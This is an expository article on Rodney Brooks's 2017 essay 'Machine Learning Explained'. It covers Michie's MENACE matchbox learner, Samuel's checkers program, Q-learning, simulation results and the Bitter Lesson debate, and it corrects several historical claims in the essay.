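# Rodney Brooks's "Machine Learning Explained" (2017)

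## The essay and its history of machine learning

*Machine Learning Explained* is an essay for general readers that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published on his blog on 28 August 2017. Machine learning means getting a program to improve at a task by adjusting numbers inside it in response to data or experience. Brooks explains it with a small example, a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned to play tic-tac-toe around 1960. He argues that the word "learning" leads people to expect too much of such systems.

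Brooks is a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He wrote about the machine learning boom as an AI veteran with a rival approach, which he had developed in robotics. In his July 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he recalls spending a decade on computer vision and robot planning before turning, in the mid-1980s, to robots that run many simple behaviours at once and keep no full model of the world. He counts that work as one of four main approaches to AI, with neural networks as another.

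The essay argues against a belief Brooks saw among journalists, managers and other people outside the field. In 2017 technology companies presented machine learning in a product as proof that the product was superior, and Brooks thought people had come to regard it as something like water or fertilizer that could be poured on a hard problem to solve it. He answered that every successful application takes slow work by researchers and engineers. They analyse the problem, pick one or several algorithms, design how the data will reach them, and sometimes spend months collecting the right data first. Even then machine learning may not work, he wrote, just as no amount of fertilizer will help a plant that needs a different climate.

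### The basic terms

A parameter is an adjustable number in a learning system. In the matchbox machine, each parameter is the number of beads of one colour in one box. Training is the stage in which the system's experience changes these numbers. In the systems Brooks describes, nothing else changes during training, because a person has already decided what the numbers are for and how they connect.

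A neural network is a learning system made of many simple connected units. Brooks describes a common type of unit in the 2018 essay. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum *x* to a value between zero and one with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For example, a unit with inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 2 and −4 has a sum of 0 and an output of 0.5. If training changes the second weight to −2, the sum becomes 1 and the output rises to about 0.73. The weights are the network's parameters. "Deep" learning uses many layers of such units, and the word "deep" refers only to the number of layers.

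People usually sort machine learning into three kinds:

- Supervised learning uses examples that each come with the right answer, called a label. An email filter can learn this way from messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam.
- Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labels. A shop might use it to sort customers into groups with similar buying habits, without anyone defining the groups beforehand.
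- Reinforcement learning uses rewards and penalties that follow the system's own actions. A news site's program might try different headlines on its readers and count each click as a reward.

Labels and rewards are easy to confuse, since both correct the system in some sense. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, carefully distinguishes them in *Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A label gives the output the system should have produced, so the system can measure its error. A reward only evaluates what the system did. Barto compares its source to a film critic, who can pan a film without any idea of what a better one would look like. The system therefore has to try things to discover what brings a high reward. Barto adds that early researchers often confused the two, and believed they were studying trial-and-error learning when they had built systems that learn from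 labels.

### What Brooks left out

The essay is mostly about reinforcement learning, which is how the matchbox machine learns. Brooks names supervised learning once, in a list of the three kinds of machine learning, and does not explain it. He says that some forms of machine learning use a very different training signal, which he promises to show "in the next chapter". He also promises a later post on recent results, including programs that master a video game and then fail completely when someone changes its colours.

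The index page of Brooks's series, *Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, lists eight essays, dated from 28 August 2017 to 15 July 2018, and none is a separate sequel on either of the promised subjects. The closest is the 2018 essay "How We Got Here", which explains supervised learning in a layered neural network. People show the network labelled images, compare its output with the labels, and use back propagation to pass the error back through the layers, so that each weight moves in the direction that would have made the answer better. The essay also covers the arrival of deep learning after 2006 and its effect on speech recognition.

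Brooks never shows the reader how a label changes a parameter. This omission matters because the 2017 essay opens with familiar products, such as voice assistants, image search, translation and fraud detection, and most of them depend heavily on learning from labelled examples. A reader who finishes the essay understands a machine that learns from winning and losing, but has to take on trust that the lessons carry over to those products. Some of the lessons do, since those systems also adjust parameters inside a structure that people designed.

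### Turing, Michie and Colossus

Brooks begins his history at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science in 1936, worked there with Donald Michie, a young classics student from Oxford who later built the matchbox machine. The two played chess every week in a local pub and discussed how a computer might play it. They had no computer available for this, so they went no further than simulations with pen and paper.

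Brooks also writes that Turing contributed to the design of Colossus, the electronic codebreaking computer at Bletchley. This is a common belief and almost certainly wrong. B. Jack Copeland (2004), in *Colossus: Its Origins and Originators*, went through the declassified records and interviewed Thomas Flowers, the Post Office engineer who built the machine. Flowers told him that Turing "made no contribution" to the design. The dates are consistent with this, since Turing left for the United States in November 1942 and was still away when work on Colossus began early in 1943. The official wartime history of the codebreaking effort, which Donald Michie wrote with two others in 1945, contains the sentence "Colossus was entirely the idea of Mr. Flowers".

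Turing did help indirectly. In July 1942 he introduced differencing, a technique that tracks where a stream of code changes from one symbol to the next. The mathematician William Tutte then used it in the statistical method that Colossus carried out. Turing also argued for building an earlier, slower machine for the same job and suggested bringing in Flowers when its designers ran into trouble. Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Contextualizing Colossus*, reject much of the popular story about Flowers as a lone genius who defied his superiors, but they agree with Copeland that Turing "had little to do with Colossus".

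### Arthur Samuel's checkers program

The first learning program in Brooks's account played checkers. Its author, Arthur Samuel, was an expert on vacuum tubes who joined IBM in 1949 and helped design the company's first commercial computers. He wrote the program on the side. He had far more computer time than academic researchers did, because IBM had to run each new machine for many hours before shipping it, to catch early faults, and Samuel could use those hours. By 1952 the program could play against a person. Samuel kept tuning it by hand, and began to wonder whether the machine could do the tuning itself. He published the results in 1959 as *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

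Samuel tried two methods. Brooks thinks the one called rote learning was what programmers now call memoization, in which the program stores the result of a calculation so that it can look it up next time. He is unsure, and says in a footnote that Samuel may have built something cleverer, which recomputed stored results after the program had searched further ahead.

The other method is closer to machine learning today. The program judged a board position with a formula that combined more than thirty measures, such as how freely the pieces could move, each multiplied by a weight. The weights were the parameters, and Barto explains how the program learned them. It looked several moves ahead and used the formula to score the positions it reached. It then worked backwards to a score for the current position, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent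 the move with the lowest. The program compared this score, which had the benefit of looking ahead, with the one the formula gave the current position directly, and changed the weights to bring the two closer together. It could therefore learn something at every move, without waiting to find out who had won. According to Brooks, the program needed only eight to ten hours of experience to play better than Samuel did.

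Brooks also says that by 1961 the program had beaten the Connecticut state checkers champion. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose own program, Chinook, later won the world title. Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM's publicity called Nealey a former state champion, but he did not win the title until 1966. The game was also poorly played. According to Chinook's analysis, it was a draw until Nealey gave up the last guard on his back row at his sixteenth move. Samuel's program later blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to escape.

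The program's later results were less impressive. Nealey played a six-game rematch by post the following year, won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Researchers nevertheless regarded checkers as solved and mostly left it alone for some 25 years. In 1992 an official at a Canadian funding agency, explaining why it had refused Schaeffer a grant, asked him whether Samuel had not solved the game thirty years earlier. Brooks's essay warns against overrating machine learning, so it is a little awkward that it repeats one of the field's oldest exaggerations.

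Brooks also describes the 1959 paper as the first use of the phrase "machine learning". IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits Samuel with coining it, as do the modern notes on an annotated copy of the paper. None of these amounts to a search of the earlier literature, and IBM was Samuel's employer. The attribution is standard and may well be correct, but it is safer to say that Samuel popularized the phrase.

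### The matchbox machine and its readers

By 1960 Michie was a senior lecturer in surgical science at the University of Edinburgh. His department had little claim to the use of a computer, so he built his learning machine by hand. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and published a report on it in 1961. A human operator drew beads from the matchboxes to choose moves, and added or removed beads after each game.

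Martin Gardner brought the idea to the public in his Mathematical Games column in *Scientific American*. In March 1962 he described MENACE and gave readers a smaller project, a matchbox machine for hexapawn, a game with three chess pawns a side on a three-by-three board. He suggested that they then try a simplified checkers, with two pieces a side on a four-by-four board. The simplest version of chess he could devise needed a five-by-five board and, he judged, too many matchboxes to be practical.

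Brooks came across the idea in 1967, when he was barely a teenager, in *We Built Our Own Computers*, a book published the year before by a group of British schoolteachers. They explained the hexapawn machine without crediting Michie or Gardner. Brooks was then building all his own hardware for AI experiments, and he passed over the matchboxes as too simple. Fifty years later he chose them for that simplicity, because a reader can see every part and follow the whole machine without any mathematics.

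### Who was first with reinforcement learning?

Brooks writes that Michie's MENACE introduced the idea of reinforcement learning by machine. He also writes that Michie's 1961 report has the earliest use of the term for a machine process, wisely adding "that I can find".

The idea is older than MENACE. Barto traces it to a 1948 report in which Turing sketched a machine with pleasure and pain signals. When the machine did not know what to do, it would choose at random and record the choice as tentative. Pain would cancel the tentative choices, and pleasure would make them permanent. This broadly resembles how MENACE's matchboxes work, though Turing did little to develop it. In the early 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built an electromechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze by a kind of reinforcement. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated reinforcement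 learning in a neural network on a digital computer. The same year, Marvin Minsky, later a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, described an analog network that learned by reinforcement in his doctoral dissertation. The dissertation's title, which Brooks gives in the 2018 essay, includes the words "Neural-Analog Reinforcement Systems". Barto also counts Samuel's checkers program as reinforcement learning, which means that Brooks had already described an earlier example a few paragraphs before MENACE.

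The narrower claim about the term is also wrong, or at best the result is a tie. Barto notes that reinforcement learning featured prominently in Minsky's survey "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". The survey appeared in January 1961, and one of its headings includes the phrase "Reinforcement Learning Systems".

MENACE was an early and unusually transparent reinforcement learner, though not the first, and it led to important later work. Michie and a colleague, R. A. Chambers, went on to build BOXES, a system that learned to balance a pole. Barto recalls that he and his students followed that work in the experiments that led to their influential 1983 paper.

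### AlphaGo and Q-learning

The last error concerns AlphaGo, the program that DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, used to beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Brooks wrote that DeepMind had built it with Q-learning, a method from 1989 that estimates the eventual reward of taking a given action in a given situation. This let him connect Michie's matchboxes directly to AlphaGo.

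A reader objected in the comments that AlphaGo's main search mechanism was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of possible continuations before each move. The reader was right that Brooks had the wrong method, although the objection alone does not prove it, because a program could use tree search to choose moves and Q-learning for training. Brooks replied that the reader might be correct and said he had been misled by a DeepMind web page, which described Q-learning in the company's earlier game players and ended by mentioning deep reinforcement learning in AlphaGo without naming the algorithm. He did not change the passage, although he did fix a slip about matchbox drawers that another reader had pointed out.

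In a later essay in the series, *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (April 2018), Brooks wrote only that reinforcement learning was at the heart of AlphaGo's success, which is accurate. His own history also includes a better ancestor for AlphaGo, Samuel's checkers program. Unlike MENACE, it looked ahead through possible moves, and it learned to score the positions it reached. Barto points out that Samuel's program was a precursor of the tree search in AlphaGo.

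## How the matchbox machine plays and learns

MENACE chooses its moves without looking ahead. It has one matchbox for each position it can face on its turn, with a drawing of the position on the front. Each box holds coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. MENACE always plays first, as O, and needs boxes only for its first four turns, because only one square is empty by the fifth.

Brooks splits the human work between two people. Donald plays against the machine on paper, while Alan operates the boxes by fixed rules, without making any decisions. On MENACE's turn, Alan finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking, and leaves it in front of the open drawer. The bead's colour determines where Donald writes the O. In Michie's own procedure, as Martin Gardner described it in *How to build a game-learning machine* (1962), the operator instead shook and tilted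 the box so that the beads rolled against a V-shaped cardboard fence, and the bead in the point of the V determined the move.

At the end of the game, the beads on the table are a record of every move MENACE chose. What Alan does with them depends on the result:

- After a loss, he keeps them out of the boxes for good.
- After a draw, he returns each bead to its box with one extra bead of the same colour.
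- After a win, he returns each bead with three extra.

These are all of MENACE's learning rules. A system's policy is the probability that it will pick each possible action in each situation, and anyone can work out MENACE's policy by counting beads. The probability of a move is the number of beads of its colour divided by the total number of beads in the box.

### From 2,201 boxes to 304

The machine would need 2,201 boxes if it had a separate one for every position it could face. On its second turn, for example, MENACE could face 72 positions, since its own O can go in any of nine squares and the opponent's X in any of the remaining eight. But many of these positions are rotations or reflections of one another. A position can have up to eight such versions, and the best move in one is also the best in the others once it is rotated or reflected to match, so Michie gave all the versions a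 single box.

| MENACE's turn | Positions | Boxes after merging | Starting beads per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 72 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 756 | 108 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,372 | 183 | 1 |
| Total | 2,201 | 304 | |

Symmetry also reduces the number of colours in a box. The empty board has nine squares but only three different moves (a corner, the middle of an edge or the centre), so the first box starts with 12 beads instead of 36. Brooks counts 1,087 parameters and 1,720 starting beads across all the boxes.

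Merging makes learning faster, because a lesson from one version of a position applies to all the others. It also makes more work for Alan, who has to recognize a rotated board and then rotate the move back. Brooks makes this mechanical with a printed table that lists a box number and a colour code for every possible board. Suppose MENACE has the centre and Donald has just played the middle of the right-hand edge. Alan looks up the board and finds box 7, which stands for the same position with the X at the top. If he draws a black bead, it means the left-hand edge on the box's diagram. A quarter turn clockwise takes that to the top edge on Donald's board, which Alan can read directly from the colour code. This is an example of front-end processing, the conversion of a real problem into the inputs that a learning system receives.

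Michie counted 287 positions, not 304. Brooks notes the difference in a footnote and says that every rebuild he found used 304, which matches his own count. He does not explain the missing 17, but he mentions elsewhere that there are 17 essentially different positions in which X threatens to complete two lines at once and O can block only one. Michie may have left those boxes out because no move in them would help, but the matching numbers could be a coincidence.

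### How much one game changes

Brooks writes that the original MENACE applied its reinforcement equally to all the moves in a game. Alan adds or removes the same number of beads in every box he has used, but one bead changes a move's probability more in a box that holds fewer beads. The table below compares three boxes that each offer three moves, where each move starts with a probability of one third.

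| Box | Start | After a loss | After a draw | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, four beads per move | 4/12 (33%) | 3/11 (27%) | 5/13 (38%) | 7/15 (47%) |
| Third turn, two beads per move | 2/6 (33%) | 1/5 (20%) | 3/7 (43%) | 5/9 (56%) |
| Fourth turn, one bead per move | 1/3 (33%) | 0/2 (0%) | 2/4 (50%) | 4/6 (67%) |

A single loss makes an opening move slightly less likely and rules out a fourth-turn move altogether.

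Michie wrote in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) that reinforcement should be strongest for the last moves and weaker towards the beginning, because a recent choice is probably more responsible for the result. He chose starting bead counts that fall with each turn to produce that pattern. Brooks, who took his description of the machine from this paper, notices that losing a fourth-turn bead means MENACE will never make that move again. He then suggests, as a natural modification, giving three beads to the last move of a won game, two to the one before and one to the one before that, although Michie's starting counts already had a similar effect.

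### Passing credit backwards

Michie was dealing with credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a final result. He developed his approach further in a program for a Pegasus 2 computer, which could play about a game a second. The program set the strength of reinforcement by counting back from the end of the game, so the odds of an opening move changed more after a short game than after a long one. Michie reasoned that a quick defeat is better evidence against the opening. The program multiplied the odds of a move instead of adding beads. For example, with a multiplier of 2, a win turns odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 3, and the move's probability rises from 2/5 to 4/7.

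He later had the program compare each result with an average of past results. A draw then counted as a reward if the program had usually been losing, and as a punishment if it had usually been winning.

All these schemes still penalize a good opening if MENACE blunders later. Gardner used a neater rule in his matchbox machine for hexapawn. After a loss, the operator removes only the bead for the machine's last move. If the operator later reaches an empty box, every move from that position has already led to defeat, so the machine resigns and the operator removes the bead for its previous move. An earlier move is therefore penalized only when the machine has no good move left in the position that followed. In the run Gardner charted, the machine lost 11 of its first 36 games and played perfectly after that.

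Q-learning does something similar with numbers, and for good results as well as bad ones. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out the rule and proved that it works under certain conditions. In slightly simplified notation, the program makes this change after every action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

- *s* is the situation and *a* is the action the program took. In MENACE these would be a box and a bead colour.
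- Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the eventual reward from taking that action in that situation.
- *r* is the immediate reward. In tic-tac-toe it is zero until the game ends.
- *s′* is the next situation, which here means the board after the opponent has replied. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest estimate for any action *b* available there.
- γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.
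- α, the learning rate, is a number between zero and one that sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose a program wins three games in a row with the same three moves. All its estimates start at 0, a win is worth 1, and α is 0.5. γ is 1, which Watkins and Dayan allow for tasks that always end.

| | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| After game 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
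| After game 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After game 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first win changes only the estimate for the last move. The second game carries some of that value back to the middle move, and the third carries some back to the opening move.

Suppose that in a fourth game the program repeats its first two moves, then tries a different third move and loses, for a reward of −1. The estimate for the new move drops from 0 to −0.5. But the estimates for the first two moves rise to about 0.31 and 0.69, because the rule updates each one using the highest estimate among the possible next moves, whichever move the program actually makes. MENACE would have lost a bead from each of the three boxes.

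Brooks writes that Q-learning is essentially the same method as MENACE's, and that only the details of reinforcement learning have changed since. I think the example shows that this gives Q-learning too little credit. MENACE's boxes have no effect on one another, while each estimate in Q-learning depends on the estimates for the next position.

Brooks also says that Watkins and Dayan proved that the method works under "reasonable assumptions". The main assumption is demanding, because the program has to try every action in every situation infinitely many times. MENACE would violate it as soon as a box ran out of one colour. The proof also assumes that the program keeps a separate entry for every pair of situation and action, as MENACE does with its beads. It does not cover programs that estimate the values with a neural network, as DeepMind's Atari players do.

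### Brooks's simulations

To find out how well the matchboxes learn, Brooks simulated MENACE on a computer with three different opponents:

- Player A moves at random.
- Player B plays perfectly and never loses.
- Player C plays perfectly except that 25% of its moves are random.

MENACE started from scratch and played 4,000 training games against one opponent. Brooks then switched the learning off and ran 100,000 test games, about as many as he needed for stable percentages. He repeated the training several times, and the results usually varied by only a few percentage points. Real matchboxes would have been too slow for this. Michie's first tournament took 16 hours for 220 games, according to Matthew Scroggs's *MENACE* (2015), and 4,000 games at that speed would take about 290 hours.

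Brooks changed one of Michie's rules for these runs, so that Alan never removes the last bead from a box. Under the original rules a box can become empty, and MENACE then resigns whenever it reaches that position. Oliver Child, a high school student who built his own copy, reports in Chalkdust's *Menace* that a perfect opponent often emptied boxes, including the first one, which left the machine unable to play. An untrained MENACE loses 76% of its games against a perfect player and draws the rest, so the first box loses about half a bead per game. If MENACE did not improve, the 12 beads in that box would last roughly 23 games. Child solved the problem by starting with more beads in the first box, but this slowed learning.

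The table gives wins, draws and losses as percentages. The last row is a player that follows two fixed rules and does not learn.

| | Against A (random) | Against B (perfect) | Against C (25% random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained MENACE | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Trained against A | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Trained against B | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
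| Trained against C | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |
| Two-rule player | 86 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 82 / 18 | 51 / 37 / 13 |

MENACE learned best by playing against Player C. If C makes four moves in a game, there is about a 32% chance that none of them is random, so MENACE regularly faces perfect play but also gets plenty of mistakes to exploit.

Training against the random player did little to prepare MENACE for the perfect player, B. In some runs, it left MENACE less than half as good against B as before. Child saw the same problem in his own simulation. A random opponent often fails to block, so MENACE wins with bad moves and gets extra beads for them. Neither of Michie's two trial runs against a random opponent led to perfect play either. He blamed overly strong reinforcement, which he said had led the program to "premature conclusions".

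Brooks was surprised that there could be more than 35,000 beads by the end of training, with as many as 6,500 for a single parameter. He tried a version in which no parameter could gain beads once it had 100, and it usually learned more slowly. He does not say why, but one likely reason is that a good move stops gaining beads at the limit while worse moves in the same box can still catch up.

### Is "overfit" the right word?

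MENACE learned to draw every game against Player B, usually after about 200 games. It was much less good at beating other players, partly because B never loses, so MENACE never received the three-bead reward for a win. B also never makes a mistake, so the positions that follow a mistake never came up in training. The boxes for those positions still had their starting beads, so when A or C blundered, MENACE often had to choose its reply at random.

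Brooks says that MENACE had "overfit" to the small number of games it saw, but it is more accurate to say that its training data left out a large part of the game and that the test then changed the opponent. In the usual sense, a system overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and then does worse on new examples of the same kind. That did not happen here, since MENACE drew 100% of its test games against B. It also did better than an untrained machine against both other players, and cut its losses against C from 53% to 14%. "Overfit" better describes the runs against Player A, where MENACE learned moves that had worked only by luck.

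### Michie's 220 games

Brooks doubts Michie's report that MENACE played well after only 220 games and was winning most of its games. Neither Brooks nor others whose simulations he had read about saw it do so well. He suspects that Michie trained the machine on carefully chosen games and then played fairly randomly against it.

Gardner's account of the tournament mostly supports Brooks. MENACE was drawing consistently after the twentieth game. Michie then began to play unsound variations to try to trap it, which worked until the machine learned to deal with them. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten. A careful player never has to lose at tic-tac-toe, so Michie could lose only by making risky moves. He made them deliberately, though, whereas Brooks imagined random play.

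This also makes the speed of the early learning easier to believe. Michie wrote that the machine learns far faster against an expert, or anyone who plays in a fixed style, than against random moves, because it has to explore only a small part of the game. His chart of the tournament shows when he changed his reply to the opening move. While he kept to one reply, MENACE needed to get only a few boxes right. I see no reason to doubt the results, but they came from one tournament against one man, and Gardner's description of the machine as a "master player" is too generous.

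### A player with two rules

The two-rule player in the table completes three in a row if it can. Otherwise it blocks the opponent from doing so, and if there is nothing to block, it moves at random. Brooks included it to show how much a person can gain from the idea of a row, which MENACE does not have. Without any training, the two-rule player wins as often against the random player as MENACE does after 4,000 games against that same player.

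Brooks also claims that the two-rule player is almost as good against Player C as MENACE ever gets. This is about right for wins, since the two-rule player wins 51% of these games and the best MENACE wins 56%. It is wrong for losses, because the two-rule player loses 13% and the best MENACE loses 2%. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two rules provide about four fifths of the improvement that MENACE gets from training against C.

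The remaining losses all happen when the opponent threatens two lines at once, since a player that always blocks can lose no other way. Preventing a double threat takes some foresight on an earlier move, and the two rules cover only the current move. MENACE doesn't look ahead either, but over thousands of games it loses beads for the earlier moves that allow a double threat, so it learns to avoid most of them.

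## What machine learning needs from people and data

MENACE can learn only because a person handles the rest of the game. Donald starts each game by handing Alan a string of nine full stops, which stands for the empty board. He keeps track of the position, decides when the game is over, and reports a loss, a draw or a win. MENACE has only numbered boxes and the beads in them, with no representation of any of this.

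Brooks argues that modern machine learning depends on people just as MENACE did, which is why he calls every successful application "hard won". Before learning starts, engineers have to choose an abstraction of the real problem, including what input the system will receive, when it should respond, and which signal will trigger changes to its parameters. Michie made those choices for MENACE, and learning could not revise them. Brooks contrasts this with a person organizing email, who can change the structure by making a folder for upcoming trips and then a subfolder for Chicago, while MENACE can never add a box or connect two of them.

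### Front-end processing in speech recognition

Brooks describes the art of front-end processing as simplifying the inputs enough to make learning fast without losing differences that matter. Michie did both by treating rotated and reflected versions of a board as the same.

Speech is harder to simplify without losing information the learning system needs. Its basic units are phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. "Pad", "pat", "bad" and "bat" share a vowel and differ only in their first and last phonemes. In older speech recognition systems, engineers wrote programs that measured the frequencies in the sound and labeled the phonemes, and the learning system received only the labels. If someone said "bad" and the program narrowly chose *p* over *b*, the learning system would receive the labels for "pad". It might correct the mistake from the surrounding words, but it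 couldn't go back to the sound.

Brooks writes that hand-built phoneme detectors limited speech recognition systems, however well the rest of the system learned. Speech recognition became much more reliable after engineers replaced them with learned detectors, which did not necessarily produce conventional phonemes. In his 2018 essay, Brooks adds that the new networks learned their first features from massive amounts of speech by many speakers.

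The speech example shows that poor front-end processing can ruin a system. But the improvement came when engineers let the system learn its own account of speech instead of relying on theirs. They still had to collect the recordings and design the network, but they no longer needed a hand-written theory of which sounds matter. This fits poorly with the essay's emphasis on how much the designer has to supply.

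### Why geometry is hard

Brooks also says that most machine learning systems are bad at preserving geometry, and so at using it. He traces the point to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A perceptron is a simple neural network that adds up weighted evidence from different parts of an image and compares the total with a threshold. Minsky and Papert prove that a perceptron cannot reliably tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each bit of evidence comes from a small patch of the image.

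A figure with three long parallel lines shows why. At each end, a short stroke joins either the top two lines or the bottom two. The figure is in one piece only if the two strokes join different pairs.

1. Start with both strokes at the top. The figure is in two pieces, so the total must be below the threshold.
2. Move only the left stroke to the bottom. The figure is now in one piece, so the move must raise the total above the threshold.
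3. Move only the right stroke instead. This also produces one piece, so it must also raise the total above the threshold.
4. Move both. No patch covers both ends, so the two increases add up and the total is higher still. But the figure is in two pieces again, and the perceptron gets it wrong.

Brooks thinks the book's insights still hold for later systems. The theorem does not apply to networks with more layers, because they can combine evidence from the two ends in other ways. Spatial tasks may still be hard for such networks to learn, but that is a separate claim that needs experimental evidence.

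The 2017 essay also leaves out convolutional networks, which were by then the standard method for labelling images. By design, these networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a pattern learned in one corner can be detected everywhere. A detector covering 3 by 3 pixels needs nine weights, while separate detectors for every position in an image of 100 by 100 pixels would need about 86,000. This is much like Michie's merging of boards, except that the built-in symmetry is a shift across the image instead of a rotation or reflection. Convolution does not by itself handle objects that are upside down or closer to the camera, so the network has to learn about those from examples.

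### What supervised learning needs

The essay leaves most of the requirements of supervised learning implicit, but a small example can show them. Suppose an engineer wants a program to predict how long a taxi trip will take. She makes distance the only input, and the program multiplies it by one parameter, *w*, the number of minutes per kilometre, which starts at 2.

The first labelled example is a trip of 5 kilometres that took 15 minutes. The program predicts 10, so its error is 5 minutes. A common rule changes the parameter like this:

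new *w* = old *w* + learning rate × error × input

With a learning rate of 0.02, *w* becomes 2 + 0.02 × 5 × 5 = 2.5. The next trip was 4 kilometres and took 12 minutes. The program predicts 10 minutes, so the error is 2 and *w* rises to 2.66. If the other trips also took about three minutes per kilometre, *w* will settle close to 3.

The engineer also needs to test the program on trips that she keeps out of training. A program that stored every training trip in a table would make no errors on those trips but couldn't predict the time for a new one. Suppose the trips she kept back include a 6-kilometre trip that took 19 minutes and an 8-kilometre trip that took 23. With *w* at 3, the program is off by one minute on each, which is good evidence that it has learned something useful.

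But suppose she collected all the trips at midday. In the rush hour, a 5-kilometre trip might take 30 minutes, but the program would still predict 15. She would not catch this error in her test, because the trips she kept back were also midday trips. MENACE had a similar problem when it trained against a perfect player and then played opponents who made mistakes.

More data alone would not solve this. If she adds rush-hour trips, the program will produce a compromise that is wrong at both times of day, because distance is its only input. She has to add the time as an input too. Brooks warns that poor front-end processing can destroy vital information in this way, and that engineers often can't tell whether the inputs or the learning method are at fault. The fault is easy to find in a program with one parameter, but it may not be when there are millions.

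### How many examples, and how many times?

Brooks writes that a system may need tens of millions of examples, and that engineers often have to show it each example hundreds of thousands of times. He rightly explains that the repetition is needed because each example pulls the parameters towards itself, so after a single pass the most recent examples would have too much influence.

The number of repetitions is far too high for the image networks of that period. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in image recognition, made roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million images. The training took five to six days on two graphics processors. At the same speed, training on 10 million images shown 100,000 times each would have taken about 140 years.

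Brooks may have confused passes through the training data with weight updates. AlexNet updated its weights after each batch of 128 images, or about 840,000 times during training. Brooks's 2018 essay gives a wider range, "thousands, or even hundreds of thousands of times", but even the bottom of that range is more than ten times the number of passes AlexNet made.

Large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next piece of text, need much more data, and their training repeats it much less. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but used less than half of the largest collection of web text.

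Brooks's claim that people need fewer examples is much better supported. Children hear at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, according to Frank (2026) in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, while even open models routinely train on trillions. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children hear under 100 million words by age 13, and models usually train on a thousand to ten thousand times more. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) estimates that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model by current standards, trained on about 9 trillion tokens. A child who heard 30,000 words a day would need roughly 820,000 years to hear that many.

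Frank also found that children get more from each hour of speech as they get older, while small language models show little such change as they train. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to five data sets covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In this model, an exponent of 1 means that each new hour of speech adds as much evidence as the one before, and a higher exponent means that later hours add more. The children's average exponents were between 10.6 and 13.3. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the language models' exponents clustered around 1.

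Word counts exaggerate the gap somewhat. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats the comparison as a rough illustration because children also see, touch and interact with the things people are talking about. Even so, that extra experience can't easily account for a difference of a thousand times or more.

### The bitter lesson and the better lesson

Brooks returned to the role of human design in March 2019, in an exchange with Rich Sutton, Barto's long-time collaborator in reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. He gave four main examples:

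- **Chess:** The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game.
- **Go:** Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, and succeeded only after they embraced it, together with learning from games that a program plays against itself.
- **Speech:** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.
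- **Vision:** Deep networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers have an incentive to add knowledge to their methods. Their computation is fixed at any given moment, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results, and it is both effective and satisfying. But computation becomes much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and the added knowledge tends to make a method less able to use the extra computation. Sutton concluded that people should build in only general methods for finding structure, of which search and learning are the most important.

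Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* six days later. He mainly objected that the human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. People had designed convolution, and for most problems they still had to design a particular network and a way to train it. They also put their knowledge into the labels. Brooks gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they can recognize red in very different light. Engineers could build that ability in, or they could pay people to label enough images for a network to learn it. Brooks saw both as ways of building in knowledge, and called it "sleight of hand" to count only the first.

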